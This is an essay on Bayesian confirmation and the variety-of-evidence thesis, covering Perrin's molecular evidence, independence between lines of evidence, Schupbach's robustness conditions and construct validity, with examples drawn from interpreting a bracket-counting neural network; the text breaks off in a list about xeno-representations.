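When two methods estimate the same number, a close match can be much stronger evidence than a loose one. Suppose a false theory could lead to any value of N from 10²² to 10²⁵, with each factor of ten equally likely. The chance that a second method would land within 10% of the first by luck is about 3%. The chance that it would land between 3 × 10²³ and 15 × 10²³, the narrowest range that the brightness of the sky could establish, is about 23%.

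Perrin's grain experiment had an even wider range of possible results. He pointed out that before he did it, nobody could be sure that the grains would thin out measurably over a few thousandths of a millimetre, or that they wouldn't all end up at the bottom. The formula would have given zero if the grains hadn't thinned out measurably, and infinity if they had all ended up at the bottom.

It isn't always obvious how close a match is. The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg believed he had confirmed Albert Einstein's formula for Brownian motion, though his grains moved four to six times as far as it predicted. Perrin disagreed, because the square of the distance in the formula is inversely proportional to the size of the grain. To fit the formula, Svedberg's grains would have had to be about 25 times smaller than he thought. The same weight of material would then have contained some 12,000 times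 as many grains, and Svedberg would almost certainly have noticed that when he counted them.

A close match is good evidence only if the methods are accurate enough to make one likely when the hypothesis is true. Four of Perrin's values, from 7.05 to 7.15, are within 2% of one another, but all are at least 17% higher than today's accepted value of about 6.02. Their closeness was a poor guide to their accuracy, but it was still good evidence for molecules, because without molecules there was little reason to expect the values to be even roughly similar.

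Whewell thought agreement was especially convincing when it was "unforeseen and uncontemplated". Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion is a good example of a prediction made in advance. *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* reports that Einstein calculated how far suspended particles should move, and wrote that a wrong prediction would be a weighty argument against the molecular theory of heat.

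Advance predictions are valuable because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. In the bracket-counting network, a researcher who thinks that x stands for position in the text will be surprised when x falls at a closing bracket, but could reword the interpretation as "position, except after a closing bracket", and reword it again if that fails. If each wording of a false interpretation has a 5% chance of fitting the next result, and the researcher will try up to ten, the chance that at least one fits is about 40%. If the original wording was the true one, the chance of finding a fit is about 81%, so allowing rewording lowers the likelihood ratio from 14 to about 2.

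Whether the hypothesis could have been adjusted to fit a result matters more than when the result was predicted. An old result can count in full if it did not influence the hypothesis, and Coko notes that nineteenth-century writers gave special weight to facts of this kind. Predicting a result in advance is the easiest way to show that it did not influence the hypothesis.

### Objections

One objection is that the argument from coincidence leaves out the interpretation's prior probability. An interpretation that was very improbable at the start can pass two good tests and still be improbable. If the candidate in the second row of the table had begun with a probability of 1 in 1,000, agreement between two lines of evidence would have raised it to only 16%.

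This is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof, but the odds formula already takes it into account. Further evidence can also overcome a low prior. Two more lines of the same strength would raise the 16% to about 97%. In his Nobel lecture, Perrin described the case for atoms in much this way, as a probability that grew into certainty as more and stronger reasons accumulated. But people may reasonably disagree about the prior, especially since the number of candidate meanings depends on how finely they are divided. Reporting the likelihood ratios separately lets readers combine them with their own priors.

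A harder objection to answer is that "the interpretation is false" covers every rival hypothesis, and each rival may give the evidence a different probability. P(e | not H) is an average of these probabilities, weighted by the rivals' plausibility, and it may include rivals that nobody has thought of.

A single close rival can greatly weaken the support that agreement provides. Suppose one of the 19 other candidates is so similar to the one both lines point to that each line would still point to the same candidate with probability 0.7 if this rival were true. Nesting depth and the number of closing brackets still needed are this similar if every string is balanced. For the other 18 rivals, the probability is 0.05 as before. After the two lines agree, the candidate and its close rival each have a probability of about 48%, and the other 18 together have about 4%. The agreement is strong evidence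 against those 18 but doesn't help distinguish the candidate from its close rival. Using an average likelihood ratio for each line doesn't fix the formula. It would give the candidate 78%, because it treats the two results as conditionally independent when they aren't. If the candidate is false, the first result makes the close rival more probable, which makes the second result more likely.

Mayo raises this problem in discussing the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that the agreement among Perrin's values ruled out experimental artefacts and so allowed him to infer a cause. Mayo replies that the agreement shows only that the values didn't match by chance. She compares the agreement to a halo that appears around someone's head in photographs from several cameras. Using several cameras rules out a hole in the film box, but the halo could still come from a mirror or a stained glass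 window. Similarly, scientists had suggested that temperature differences and currents in the liquid caused Brownian motion.

Her solution is to look for evidence that would be improbable under a class of rival explanations, including those nobody has listed. If anything outside the liquid were pushing the grains, neighbouring grains should tend to move in the same direction. If molecular collisions were responsible, each grain should move independently, and the distances they move should follow the bell-shaped curve that describes random errors. Perrin could test this using 500 measured movements, without knowing what the outside influence might be.

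Agreement can't rule out every unknown rival to H, but many practical questions don't require that. To compare H with a particular rival R, researchers can replace P(e | not H) with P(e | R) in the formula to get the odds between the two. They can then design tests aimed at that rival. Even if H turns out far better than R, some third interpretation may be better than both.

A final objection is that the agreeing results may have been selected. Suppose a researcher tries ten lines of evidence and publishes two that agree. As before, each line would point to the favoured candidate with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. A reader who thinks the researcher tried only these two lines will give the candidate a probability of 91%. If the reader knows that there were ten, and that the researcher would have published any two that pointed to this candidate, the probability falls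 to 38%, because at least two lines out of ten are much more likely to point to a false candidate than two out of two. If the reader also learns that the other eight all pointed to something else, it falls to about 0.1%.

Results can be selected for agreement without dishonesty. In the introduction to *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), Soler notes that reviewers often hold up a paper until it includes a further result that agrees with the first. If a disagreeing result would have kept the paper unpublished, readers will see more agreement than the research actually found. Perrin's table also leaves out some results that disagree with the rest. The speed of silver ions in water gave values of N between 6.3 and 10.8 × 10²³, but potassium gave about 3 and caesium about 2.5. Perrin discussed these low values openly and suggested reasons for them,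 yet the range in his table starts at 6.

People may also look harder for mistakes when results disagree. Einstein had another way to find N, from the viscosity of sugar solutions, but its results at first differed from those of other methods, according to editors' notes in the Einstein Papers. Einstein took the difference seriously and drew Perrin's attention to the method, and Jacques Bancelin then tested the formula in Perrin's laboratory. The Einstein Papers' *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* reports that a recalculation then gave 6.56 × 10²³, and that Bancelin's further experiments gave 7.0 × 10²³, almost exactly Perrin's figure. Scientists are right to correct any mistake they find, but if they recheck only the results that disagree, they will miss mistakes that happen to produce agreement.

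Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing their methods in advance, reporting every result and keeping analysts from seeing one another's answers until they have finished. The Event Horizon Telescope team, which published the first image of a black hole's surroundings in 2019, began its image processing with a blind stage. No other instrument had the resolution needed to check the image. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, argue that the image is trustworthy because several different analyses of the data produced it. But these analyses all used the same data, so their agreement can do little to rule out a fault in the data.

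Reporting the failures does little to weaken the case for a true interpretation. In the ten-line example, if seven lines pointed to the candidate and three pointed to something else, the odds in its favour would still be over 100,000 to 1, provided the results were conditionally independent. Perfect agreement would be more suspicious, since ten lines that are each right 70% of the time will all be right only about 3% of the time.

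## When are two lines of evidence independent?

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the right answer only when the results are conditionally independent. Such results should still tend to agree if both methods are good, because both respond to the same fact.

In another invented example, two lines of evidence each have a 0.8 chance of giving a "yes" if the interpretation is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. The interpretation is initially as likely to be true as false, so the second line starts with a 0.5 chance of a "yes". A "yes" from the first line raises the interpretation's probability to 0.8, which raises the second line's chance of a "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the results are connected only in this way, they are conditionally independent, so someone who already knew that the interpretation was true would put the second line's chance at 0.8 whatever the first line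 had shown. Each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and because the results are conditionally independent, two have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose that half the time the two lines must give the same result, and the rest of the time they are conditionally independent. If the interpretation is true, the chance of two yeses is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72. If it is false, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 6.

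| How often the lines stand or fall together | Chance of two yeses if true | Chance of two yeses if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 10% of the time | 0.656 | 0.056 | 11.7 |
| 50% of the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Always | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

Even a 10% overlap reduces the ratio by more than a quarter, because independent lines so rarely agree on a false interpretation that a small overlap makes a large difference. An overlap that existed only when the interpretation was true would instead raise the ratio from 16 to 18. The ratio falls because of a *shared fault*, an error or assumption common to two lines of evidence that can make them agree on a false interpretation.

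Adding more lines of evidence with the same fault adds little. If ten lines are each right 80% of the time and are independent, ten positive results have a likelihood ratio of over a million. If the lines are instead all right or all wrong together half the time, the ratio is only about 4.5. Ten independent lines would all be right only 11% of the time, so a unanimous result mostly comes from the cases where the lines were not independent.

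### Different methods with the same fault

Researchers can measure conditional independence directly only if they have many cases in which they already know the truth. They usually have to judge it by whether the lines of evidence use different instruments, data or assumptions, but none of these differences guarantees it.

In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that they had measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) compares OPERA with ICARUS, an experiment that had its own detector but used the same neutrino beams from CERN. ICARUS could therefore reveal a defect in OPERA's detector, and such a defect became the official explanation of the result. But a problem with the beams could have distorted both experiments' results.

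Different data can share a fault too. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives the example of unusually warm years in the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe. Both are signs of climate change, but the El Niño weather pattern can also cause both. Similarly, recordings from two rats could both suggest that a cell encodes the north corner of a box, when the cell actually responds to speed and both rats run faster there.

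Methods that rest on different assumptions can still share a fault that isn't part of either method. For example, the selective reviewing and rechecking described earlier could make two otherwise unconnected methods agree.

Two lines of evidence can fail to be conditionally independent even when both methods work perfectly, because two interpretations can be so similar that both methods support the wrong one. Nesting depth and the closing brackets still needed are one such pair of interpretations.

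Conversely, results from one instrument can be conditionally independent if its only errors are random and we know how often they happen. But we often don't know whether an instrument works at all.

### When repetition beats variety

According to the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002).

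In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always gives a correct report, and an unreliable one reports "yes" with probability a, regardless of the truth. In the full model, the instrument tests a consequence of the hypothesis, and this consequence can occasionally hold when the hypothesis is false. The formulas below are for the simplest case, in which the consequence holds exactly when the hypothesis is true.

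If the hypothesis is true, an instrument can report "yes" because it is reliable or because it is unreliable and happens to do so, which has a total probability of r + (1−r)a. If the hypothesis is false, only an unreliable instrument can report "yes", which has probability (1−r)a. Two instruments whose reliabilities are independent therefore give a likelihood ratio of

[(r + (1−r)a) / ((1−r)a)]².

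When one instrument reports "yes" twice, it is either reliable both times or unreliable both times. If it is unreliable, the chance of two yeses is a². The likelihood ratio is therefore

(r + (1−r)a²) / ((1−r)a²).

With r = a = 0.2, using two instruments gives a ratio of about 5.1, and using one instrument twice gives 7.25, so repeating the test provides stronger evidence here than using a second, equally good instrument.

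This is because the second "yes" is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. An unreliable instrument reports "yes" only a fifth of the time, so it seldom gives two in a row. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after one "yes" and to 76% after two. If each "yes" comes from a different instrument, the probability that at least one is reliable reaches only 67%.

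Repetition raises the chance of agreement on a true hypothesis from 13% to 23%, because one reliable instrument is enough to produce both yeses. It also raises the risk of agreement on a false one, but only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

Comparing the two formulas shows when this happens. Two instruments are better if

(r + (1−r)a)² > (1−r)(r + (1−r)a²).

Multiplying out both sides, cancelling (1−r)²a² and dividing by r leaves r + 2(1−r)a > 1−r, which is the same as (1−r)(1−a) < 1/2. So repetition is better only if both r and a are fairly low. It is never better if the instrument is more likely than not to be reliable, or if an unreliable instrument would report "yes" at least half the time.

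### Instruments that make the same mistake again

Claveau objected that scientific instruments rarely fail in this way. Suppose an economist calculates the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment in several countries, and treats it as evidence that generous benefits cause unemployment. The correlation may be misleading because something else causes both. Repeating the calculation on the same data would give the same number, and nobody would think this made the causal claim more likely. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, however, an unreliable calculation could give a different answer each time, so getting the same answer twice would increase our trust in it.

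Claveau therefore changed one assumption, so that an unreliable instrument is stuck on one answer, which is "yes" with probability a and "no" otherwise. The ratio for two instruments doesn't change, but a second "yes" from the same instrument now adds nothing, because the instrument would repeat its first answer whether it was reliable or stuck. Two independent instruments are then better than one used twice whenever there is some chance that they are reliable.

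| r | a | Two instruments | One used twice, random if unreliable | One used twice, stuck if unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 36 | 26 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 441 | 101 | 21 |

Claveau's assumption seems closer to how most research goes wrong. He points out that physicists would probably have been indifferent if the OPERA team had got the same result again with the same equipment, because they suspected a fault that would recur. But real instruments can have both kinds of fault, and some have neither. Anyone who knows that a clock is always ten seconds late can still use it to tell the time. Claveau left such cases out of his model.

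### Testing a different consequence

Researchers can also vary evidence by testing different consequences of a hypothesis. Bovens and Hartmann found that this can weaken the support for the hypothesis when one doubtful instrument tests them all, and a second positive result can even make the hypothesis less probable. Claveau and Grenier showed that the problem remains when an unreliable instrument always gives the same answer, and that it can occur even if the instrument is probably reliable.

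In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. It has two possible consequences, each of which has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. The instrument has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of being stuck on "yes". A "yes" about the first consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. Testing the same consequence again leaves it at 79%, but a "yes" about the second consequence lowers it to 67%.

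This happens because, even if the hypothesis is true, each consequence is uncommon and both hold only about 11% of the time. Two yeses therefore suggest that the instrument always reports "yes". The probability of this rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

Using a separate instrument for each consequence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a second example, positive results from two independent instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 85% if they test the same consequence, and to 79% if they test different ones. The second positive result raises the probability in both cases, but raises it more when it confirms that an uncommon consequence held.

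Both examples need consequences that are more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is false than to be present when it is true. Claveau and Grenier note that more medical screening tests have the corresponding property than the opposite one, so this condition isn't unusual. Their results still show that two fully independent instruments always provide stronger evidence than one used twice, whether they test the same consequence or different ones.

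### Partial independence

Most lines of evidence share some but not all of their possible faults. Claveau also modelled these intermediate cases, using a number d that runs from 0 (fully shared reliability) to 1 (full independence). He set the probability that both instruments are reliable at r^(1+d), and used similar formulas for the probability that both are stuck on the same answer. Under this measure, greater independence sometimes weakened the evidence, but only if each instrument had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Claveau suggested this might be more a warning about very weak evidence than a refutation of the thesis. When Claveau and Grenier added different consequences, they found that greater independence could weaken the evidence at every level of reliability.

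Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that the measure is faulty because it sometimes produces negative probabilities. For example, with r = 0.025, a = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the probability that the first instrument is reliable and the second is stuck on "yes" is about −0.03%. Landes notes that Claveau and Grenier's paper has the same inconsistency. Their comparisons of full independence with full sharing still hold, because the measure gives valid probabilities in those two cases.

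Landes proposed a simpler measure, which takes a weighted average of the two extremes. This resembles the earlier illustration, in which two lines succeeded or failed together half the time, except that here the instruments share their reliability. With this measure, more independence always strengthens the evidence in Claveau's original model. If r = a = 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 2.25 with fully shared reliability, 2.6 halfway to independence, 3.9 at nine-tenths and 5.1 at full independence, so most of the increase comes after the halfway point.

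However, some of Claveau's exceptions occur where all his probabilities are positive. Landes attributes these to the peculiar path that the measure takes between the two extremes. This complaint is reasonable, but it means that the effect of a little more independence depends on which shared faults someone removes. Removing faults that could make both instruments wrongly report "yes" will help more than removing faults that could make both wrongly report "no".

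### Biased instruments that still respond to the truth

So far we have assumed that an unreliable instrument's reports carry no information about the hypothesis and that a reliable instrument is never wrong. Osimani and Landes drop both assumptions in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. In their model, reliable instruments make random errors, and unreliable ones are biased towards "yes" but can still report "no". They had in mind cases such as medical studies in which a sponsor's interests make a favourable result more likely.

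The thesis fails in this model too, but for a different reason. Two yeses from one instrument suggest that it is biased. This usually weakens the evidence, but strengthens it if a "yes" from a biased instrument has a higher likelihood ratio than a "yes" from a reliable one. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* explains that the probability we assign to bias doesn't affect whether it is better to use one instrument twice or two different instruments.

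For example, suppose an unbiased study finds that a drug works with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't, for a likelihood ratio of 16. A biased study always finds that the drug works if it does, but also has a 20% chance of a false positive, so its likelihood ratio is only 5. If a study is equally likely to be of either kind, positive results from two independent studies give a ratio of about 52, while two positive results from repeating one study give about 39. Repetition gives the higher ratio only if the biased study's false positive rate is below 6.25%, where its own ratio exceeds 16. Even at 6%, the advantage is tiny, about 269 to 268. Osimani and Landes conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

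### Instruments that depend on the hypothesis

All these comparisons assume that whether the instrument works is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. Bovens and Hartmann also considered instruments that we trust because of a theory connected to the hypothesis. In that case, we might be right about both the hypothesis and the instrument or wrong about both, as when a researcher's general view of a brain area supports both an interpretation of its cells and the method used to test it.

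Suppose an instrument has an 80% chance of being reliable if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A reliable instrument is always correct, and an unreliable one gives a "yes" a fifth of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 5.25. If the hypothesis started at 90%, the instrument has a 74% chance of being reliable overall. An instrument with that same chance regardless of the hypothesis would give a ratio of about 15. The first ratio is lower because the instrument is less likely to be reliable when the hypothesis is false, which is when we need it to detect the mistake.

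If the hypothesis started at a probability of 10%, the connection helps instead. An instrument with the same overall reliability (now 26%), but whose reliability didn't depend on the hypothesis, would give a ratio of only 2.8. So dependence on the hypothesis isn't always a disadvantage, but it is a poor basis for treating an already popular interpretation as secure.

### What survives of the rule

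Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. It is most secure for systematic faults. If an instrument might be stuck on the wrong answer, using it again can't reveal this, but using another instrument without the same fault can. Repetition helps with random faults. Recording a rat's cell again in the same box could expose a noisy electrode, but it couldn't show that the cell responds to speed.

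The case for variety is also stronger when researchers are planning their tests than when they already have two positive reports. Suppose Bovens and Hartmann's instruments have r = a = 0.2 and the hypothesis starts at even odds. Someone who runs two tests and chooses the more probable answer will be right 65% of the time with two instruments, but only 60% of the time with one instrument used twice, which is no better than using it once. Two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments, but contradictory reports from one instrument show that it is unreliable and leave the probability of the hypothesis unchanged.

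Testing the instrument on something already known is a more direct way to get the benefit of repetition. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of checking an archaeological dating method on objects with dates carved into them. In their model with r = a = 0.2, a correct "yes" on one known case followed by a "yes" about the hypothesis gives a likelihood ratio of 7.25, the same as two yeses about the hypothesis. Unlike repetition, known cases can also expose an instrument stuck on "yes" or "no", because it will fail any case where the other answer is correct.

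Checking an instrument on known cases only helps if it works as well on the unknown case. A dating method might work on carved stone and fail on wood, and a second method with the same weakness would agree with the first. We should therefore ask whether a second line of evidence could give a different result if the first were wrong in a particular way. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach has proposed a similar criterion as an alternative to independence.

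## How can evidence be chosen to rule out rival interpretations?

A new line of evidence is especially useful if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier ones left open. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), developed this idea into an account of what makes evidence varied. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual size and shape were responsible. He then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants. A vital force in living matter could still have explained the motion, but Brown ruled this out by observing it in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx.

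These experiments were far from independent. Something about the water or the way Brown suspended the grains could have caused the motion every time. The results weren't conditionally independent either, because if a vital force had been responsible, seeing the motion in one kind of pollen would have made it more likely in the next. But each experiment ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had not, and Schupbach argues that this is the kind of variety that matters.

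### Schupbach's conditions

Let R be a result that several methods have already given, H the hypothesis we want to support and H′ a rival. Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis h explains a result e by

power(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)].

This is 1 if h guarantees e, −1 if h rules out e, and 0 if h makes no difference to e. He then gives five conditions under which a new method supports H.

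| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Past detections | Earlier methods all gave R | E = R₁ & R₂ & … & Rₙ₋₁ |
| Success | H and H′ both explain those results | power(E, H) > 0 and power(E, H′) > 0 |
| Competition | H and H′ can't both be true, or H explains nothing further once we accept H′ | P(H & H′) = 0, or power(E, H \| H′) ≤ 0 |
| Discrimination | H strongly explains why a new method would give R, and H′ strongly explains why it wouldn't | power(Rₙ, H \| E) ≈ 1 and power(not Rₙ, H′ \| E) ≈ 1 |
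| New detection | The new method gives R | We learn Rₙ |

The competition condition has two versions because rivals don't always contradict each other. Molecular collisions and a vital force could both move a pollen grain, but if either is enough to explain the motion, the motion gives us no reason to accept the other as well.

Together, these conditions make the new result almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true. When H and H′ can't both be true, the probability of H after the new result is about

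h / (h + c × q),

where h is the probability of H before the result, c is the probability that neither H nor H′ is true, and q is the chance of the result in that case. Suppose H starts at 30%, H′ at 60% and "neither" at 10%, and that q is 1. H then rises to 75%. If H′ had started at only 5% and "neither" at 65%, H would have risen to just 32%. So it usually pays to aim a test at the most plausible rival that is still standing.

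### Choosing a string of brackets

Suppose a researcher doesn't know the bracket network's rule and has recorded x only on strings of opening brackets, such as `((((`, where depth always equals position.

Suppose depth and position each start at 45%, and the other 10% covers unrelated quantities that would match x on half of these strings by chance. After ten strings, the unrelated quantities fall to about 0.01%, and depth and position are at almost exactly 50% each. Another hundred strings of opening brackets would still leave depth and position at about 50% each.

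At the end of `()()`, however, position is 4 and depth is 0. If recordings are wrong 1% of the time, a reading of 0 is at least 99 times as likely if the state encodes depth as it is if the state encodes position. A reading of 0 on this one string therefore raises the probability that the state encodes depth from 50% to about 99%.

Even so, `()()` isn't the best choice if the researcher has thought of more than two interpretations.

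| Characters so far | Position | Depth | Opening brackets so far | Opening brackets since the last closing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `((((` | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `()()` | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `(()` | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A reading of 0 after `()()` fits both depth and the number of opening brackets since the last closing one. The four interpretations each predict a different reading after the shorter string `(()`. Writing down what each one predicts before choosing a test is therefore worthwhile.

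### Measurements and models

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Brownian motion but argues that the account fails for many comparisons between theoretical models. Suppose two models of an epidemic both predict that a health programme will end it. Even if the programme would work, that alone can't explain why both models predict it. We would also have to suppose that both models are good enough to predict the programme's effect correctly, and not just by luck.

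Suppose the models make incompatible assumptions about how the disease spreads. If we think the difference matters, at most one model can be right for good reasons, so we can't explain their agreement by saying that both are. If we think it doesn't matter, we must expect both models to give the same answer whether or not they are right, so no rival explanation predicts a disagreement. Harris adds that being unsure whether the difference matters doesn't help, since Schupbach's conditions fail either way.

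This criticism doesn't apply to measurements in general. A recording of x depends causally on x, so the hypothesis that x tracks depth can explain the readings, as long as the equipment works. An epidemic, by contrast, has no effect on what follows from a model's equations.

But one of Harris's examples does apply to measurements. An investigator knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder and that everyone else can only guess. In a version with invented numbers, there are five people in the room and four equally likely suspects, and the guesses are random. If each person questioned names the same suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 25% to 40% after one answer, then to 55%, 70%, 85% and finally 100%. Yet from the second answer onwards, it is impossible that everyone questioned saw the murder. Similarly, agreement between two ways of analysing a recording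 can be useful even if their assumptions contradict each other, provided that one of the analyses is probably right.

Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, raises a different objection, meant to cover experiments as well as models. Schupbach requires H to make the new result almost certain. Lehtinen argues that researchers could be this confident only if they already thought the change of method was irrelevant, and then they would learn almost nothing.

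For measurements, this seems to confuse the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true with the result's overall probability. A researcher who can't decide between depth and position is almost certain that x will be 0 after `()()` if x stands for depth, but thinks the overall chance of a 0 is only about half. Lehtinen is right, though, that near-certainty isn't necessary. In the murder case, once one person has named a suspect, the chance that a second will name the same one is only 34% if the suspect is guilty, compared with 19% if not.

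The rest of Lehtinen's account mostly concerns a problem that only models have. One example is the Volterra principle, which says that a poison affecting predators and prey alike leaves fewer predators and more prey. Modellers first derived it by assuming that the prey can't hide, and later derived it without that assumption. The second derivation gave them more reason to think the principle depends on what the models had in common, but it wasn't new evidence about real animals. Unlike an experimental result, which is already evidence about the world, agreement between models needs an indirect connection to observations.

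Lehtinen finds such a connection in climate science. Models that share an assumption about carbon dioxide but treat clouds differently may all reproduce past temperatures and predict future warming. Their agreement suggests that both results depend on the shared assumption, so the temperature record supports the forecast more strongly than it otherwise would.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

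Psychologists can't observe anxiety or perception directly, so they had to work out how to test claims about hidden quantities. Many took their approach from the physicist P. W. Bridgman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his 1927 claim that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Taken literally, this would mean that a questionnaire and a heart monitor can't both measure anxiety, because each defines its own concept.

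*Operationism again* describes Grace's argument that psychologists had misunderstood Bridgman, whose own examples used several operations for one concept. In Grace's view, psychologists began to measure the same hidden variable in several ways in the 1950s, and so dropped the idea that one operation is enough. Grace emphasizes a 1956 article by Garner, Hake and Eriksen. The term *converging operations* now means a set of procedures that together narrow the possible explanations of a result.

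Suppose people need to see a swear word for longer than a neutral word before they can report it. They might be slower to perceive it or embarrassed to say it. An experimenter could ask them to say "table" when they see the swear word, and to say the swear word when they see "table". If people are now slow to respond to "table", they probably have difficulty saying the swear word. If they are still slow to respond to the swear word, they probably have difficulty perceiving it. Both procedures use the same screen and the same people, but together they separate two explanations that neither could separate alone.

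*Converging operations revisited* (Proffitt and Bertenthal, 1990) discusses the same strategy for studying babies, who can't say what they perceive. A baby who looks longer at one picture than at another has noticed some difference between them, but finding out which difference takes further comparisons.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, examined how to show that a test measures what it is supposed to. This is fairly simple when the test can be compared with a separate criterion. For instance, a psychologist can give trainee pilots an aptitude test and calculate how well the scores correlate with their later flying performance. Anxiety has no such criterion, so a psychologist who designs an anxiety test has to establish its *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the unobservable quantity it is meant to measure.

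Cronbach and Meehl proposed choosing evidence with a *nomological network* ("lawful network" in Trochim's *The Nomological Network*), a set of laws connecting the hidden quantity to other quantities and to things we can observe. A theory of anxiety might predict that it rises before an exam, falls after a sedative and makes hard tasks harder. If the test measures anxiety, the scores should fit all three predictions. When one fails, either the test or the theory could be wrong, so a single prediction is rarely decisive. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* reports that few psychologists use such networks to quantify construct validity and concludes that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

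### When the agreement comes from the method

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to check whether methods agree only because they share a fault. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different traits. To test both, a psychologist measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts the correlations in a table.

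Suppose a psychologist measures two unrelated traits, sociability and diligence, in office workers, using a questionnaire and ratings by their colleagues. People who think well of themselves give flattering answers to every question, and colleagues give people they like high ratings for everything. These biases differ between the two methods, but in each score the method's bias accounts for 60% of the variation, the trait for 9%, and chance for the rest. People who think well of themselves also tend to be well liked, so the two biases correlate at 0.75.

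The correlation between the two measures of sociability is then 0.09 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.54, and the other correlations are calculated in the same way.

| | Sociability, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Sociability, colleagues | Diligence, colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability, questionnaire | 0.69 | | | |
| Diligence, questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.69 | | |
| Sociability, colleagues | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.69 | |
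| Diligence, colleagues | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The diagonal contains each score's reliability, which here is its correlation with itself when the psychologist repeats the measurement. These numbers are the highest in the table, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains they should be.

The questionnaire's sociability scores correlate at 0.54 with colleagues' ratings of sociability, but they correlate almost as well, at 0.45, with their ratings of diligence, because nearly all of the agreement between the two methods comes from the bias. A psychologist who measured only sociability would miss this and might conclude that both methods work.

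With better methods, the correlation of 0.54 between the two measures of sociability could be real evidence. Suppose the trait accounted for 49% of the variation in scores and each method's bias for 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two biases. The two measures would still correlate at 0.54, but different traits would correlate at only 0.10 within a method and 0.05 across methods. The scores would be more valid than before, even though their reliabilities would fall from 0.69 to 0.59.

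However, the table doesn't always show where agreement comes from. Its numbers would be exactly the same if sociable people really were more diligent, with a correlation of 0.83 between the traits, and the trait accounted for 54% of each score and an unshared bias for 15%. To tell these cases apart, the psychologist needs other evidence about how closely the traits are related, or a comparison trait known to be unrelated to sociability.

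The same check applies to the bracket network. A researcher should choose strings in which depth and position are unrelated, then check that a method for reading depth from x doesn't find position just as easily.

### When the right interpretation is not on the list

All these methods work best against rivals that someone has thought of. In the earlier example, eliminating H′ raised the probability of H from 30% to 75%, but it also raised that of "neither" from 10% to 25%. A test can't distinguish H from an unlisted interpretation that predicts the same result.

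Sometimes a test shows that the list of interpretations is incomplete. Suppose a researcher has considered only whether x encodes position or the number of opening brackets so far. After `()()`, these interpretations predict that x will be 4 or 2, respectively, but x is 0. The sensible conclusion is that both are wrong, but a comparison between them would still favour whichever came closer. It is therefore important to check how well the best candidate fits, as well as whether it beats the others.

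Interpretation is harder if people have no concept for what an internal variable stands for. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call such states *xeno-representations* and distinguish identifying an internal property from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a property if they can locate it, detect it reliably and change it with predictable effects. They can then refer to it by its coordinates or by the procedure that finds it. Converging evidence can therefore establish that a network has and uses a stable internal variable, even if nobody can say what the variable means.

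Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of a xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure in many contexts.
2. Interventions on it change the network's later computation or behaviour.
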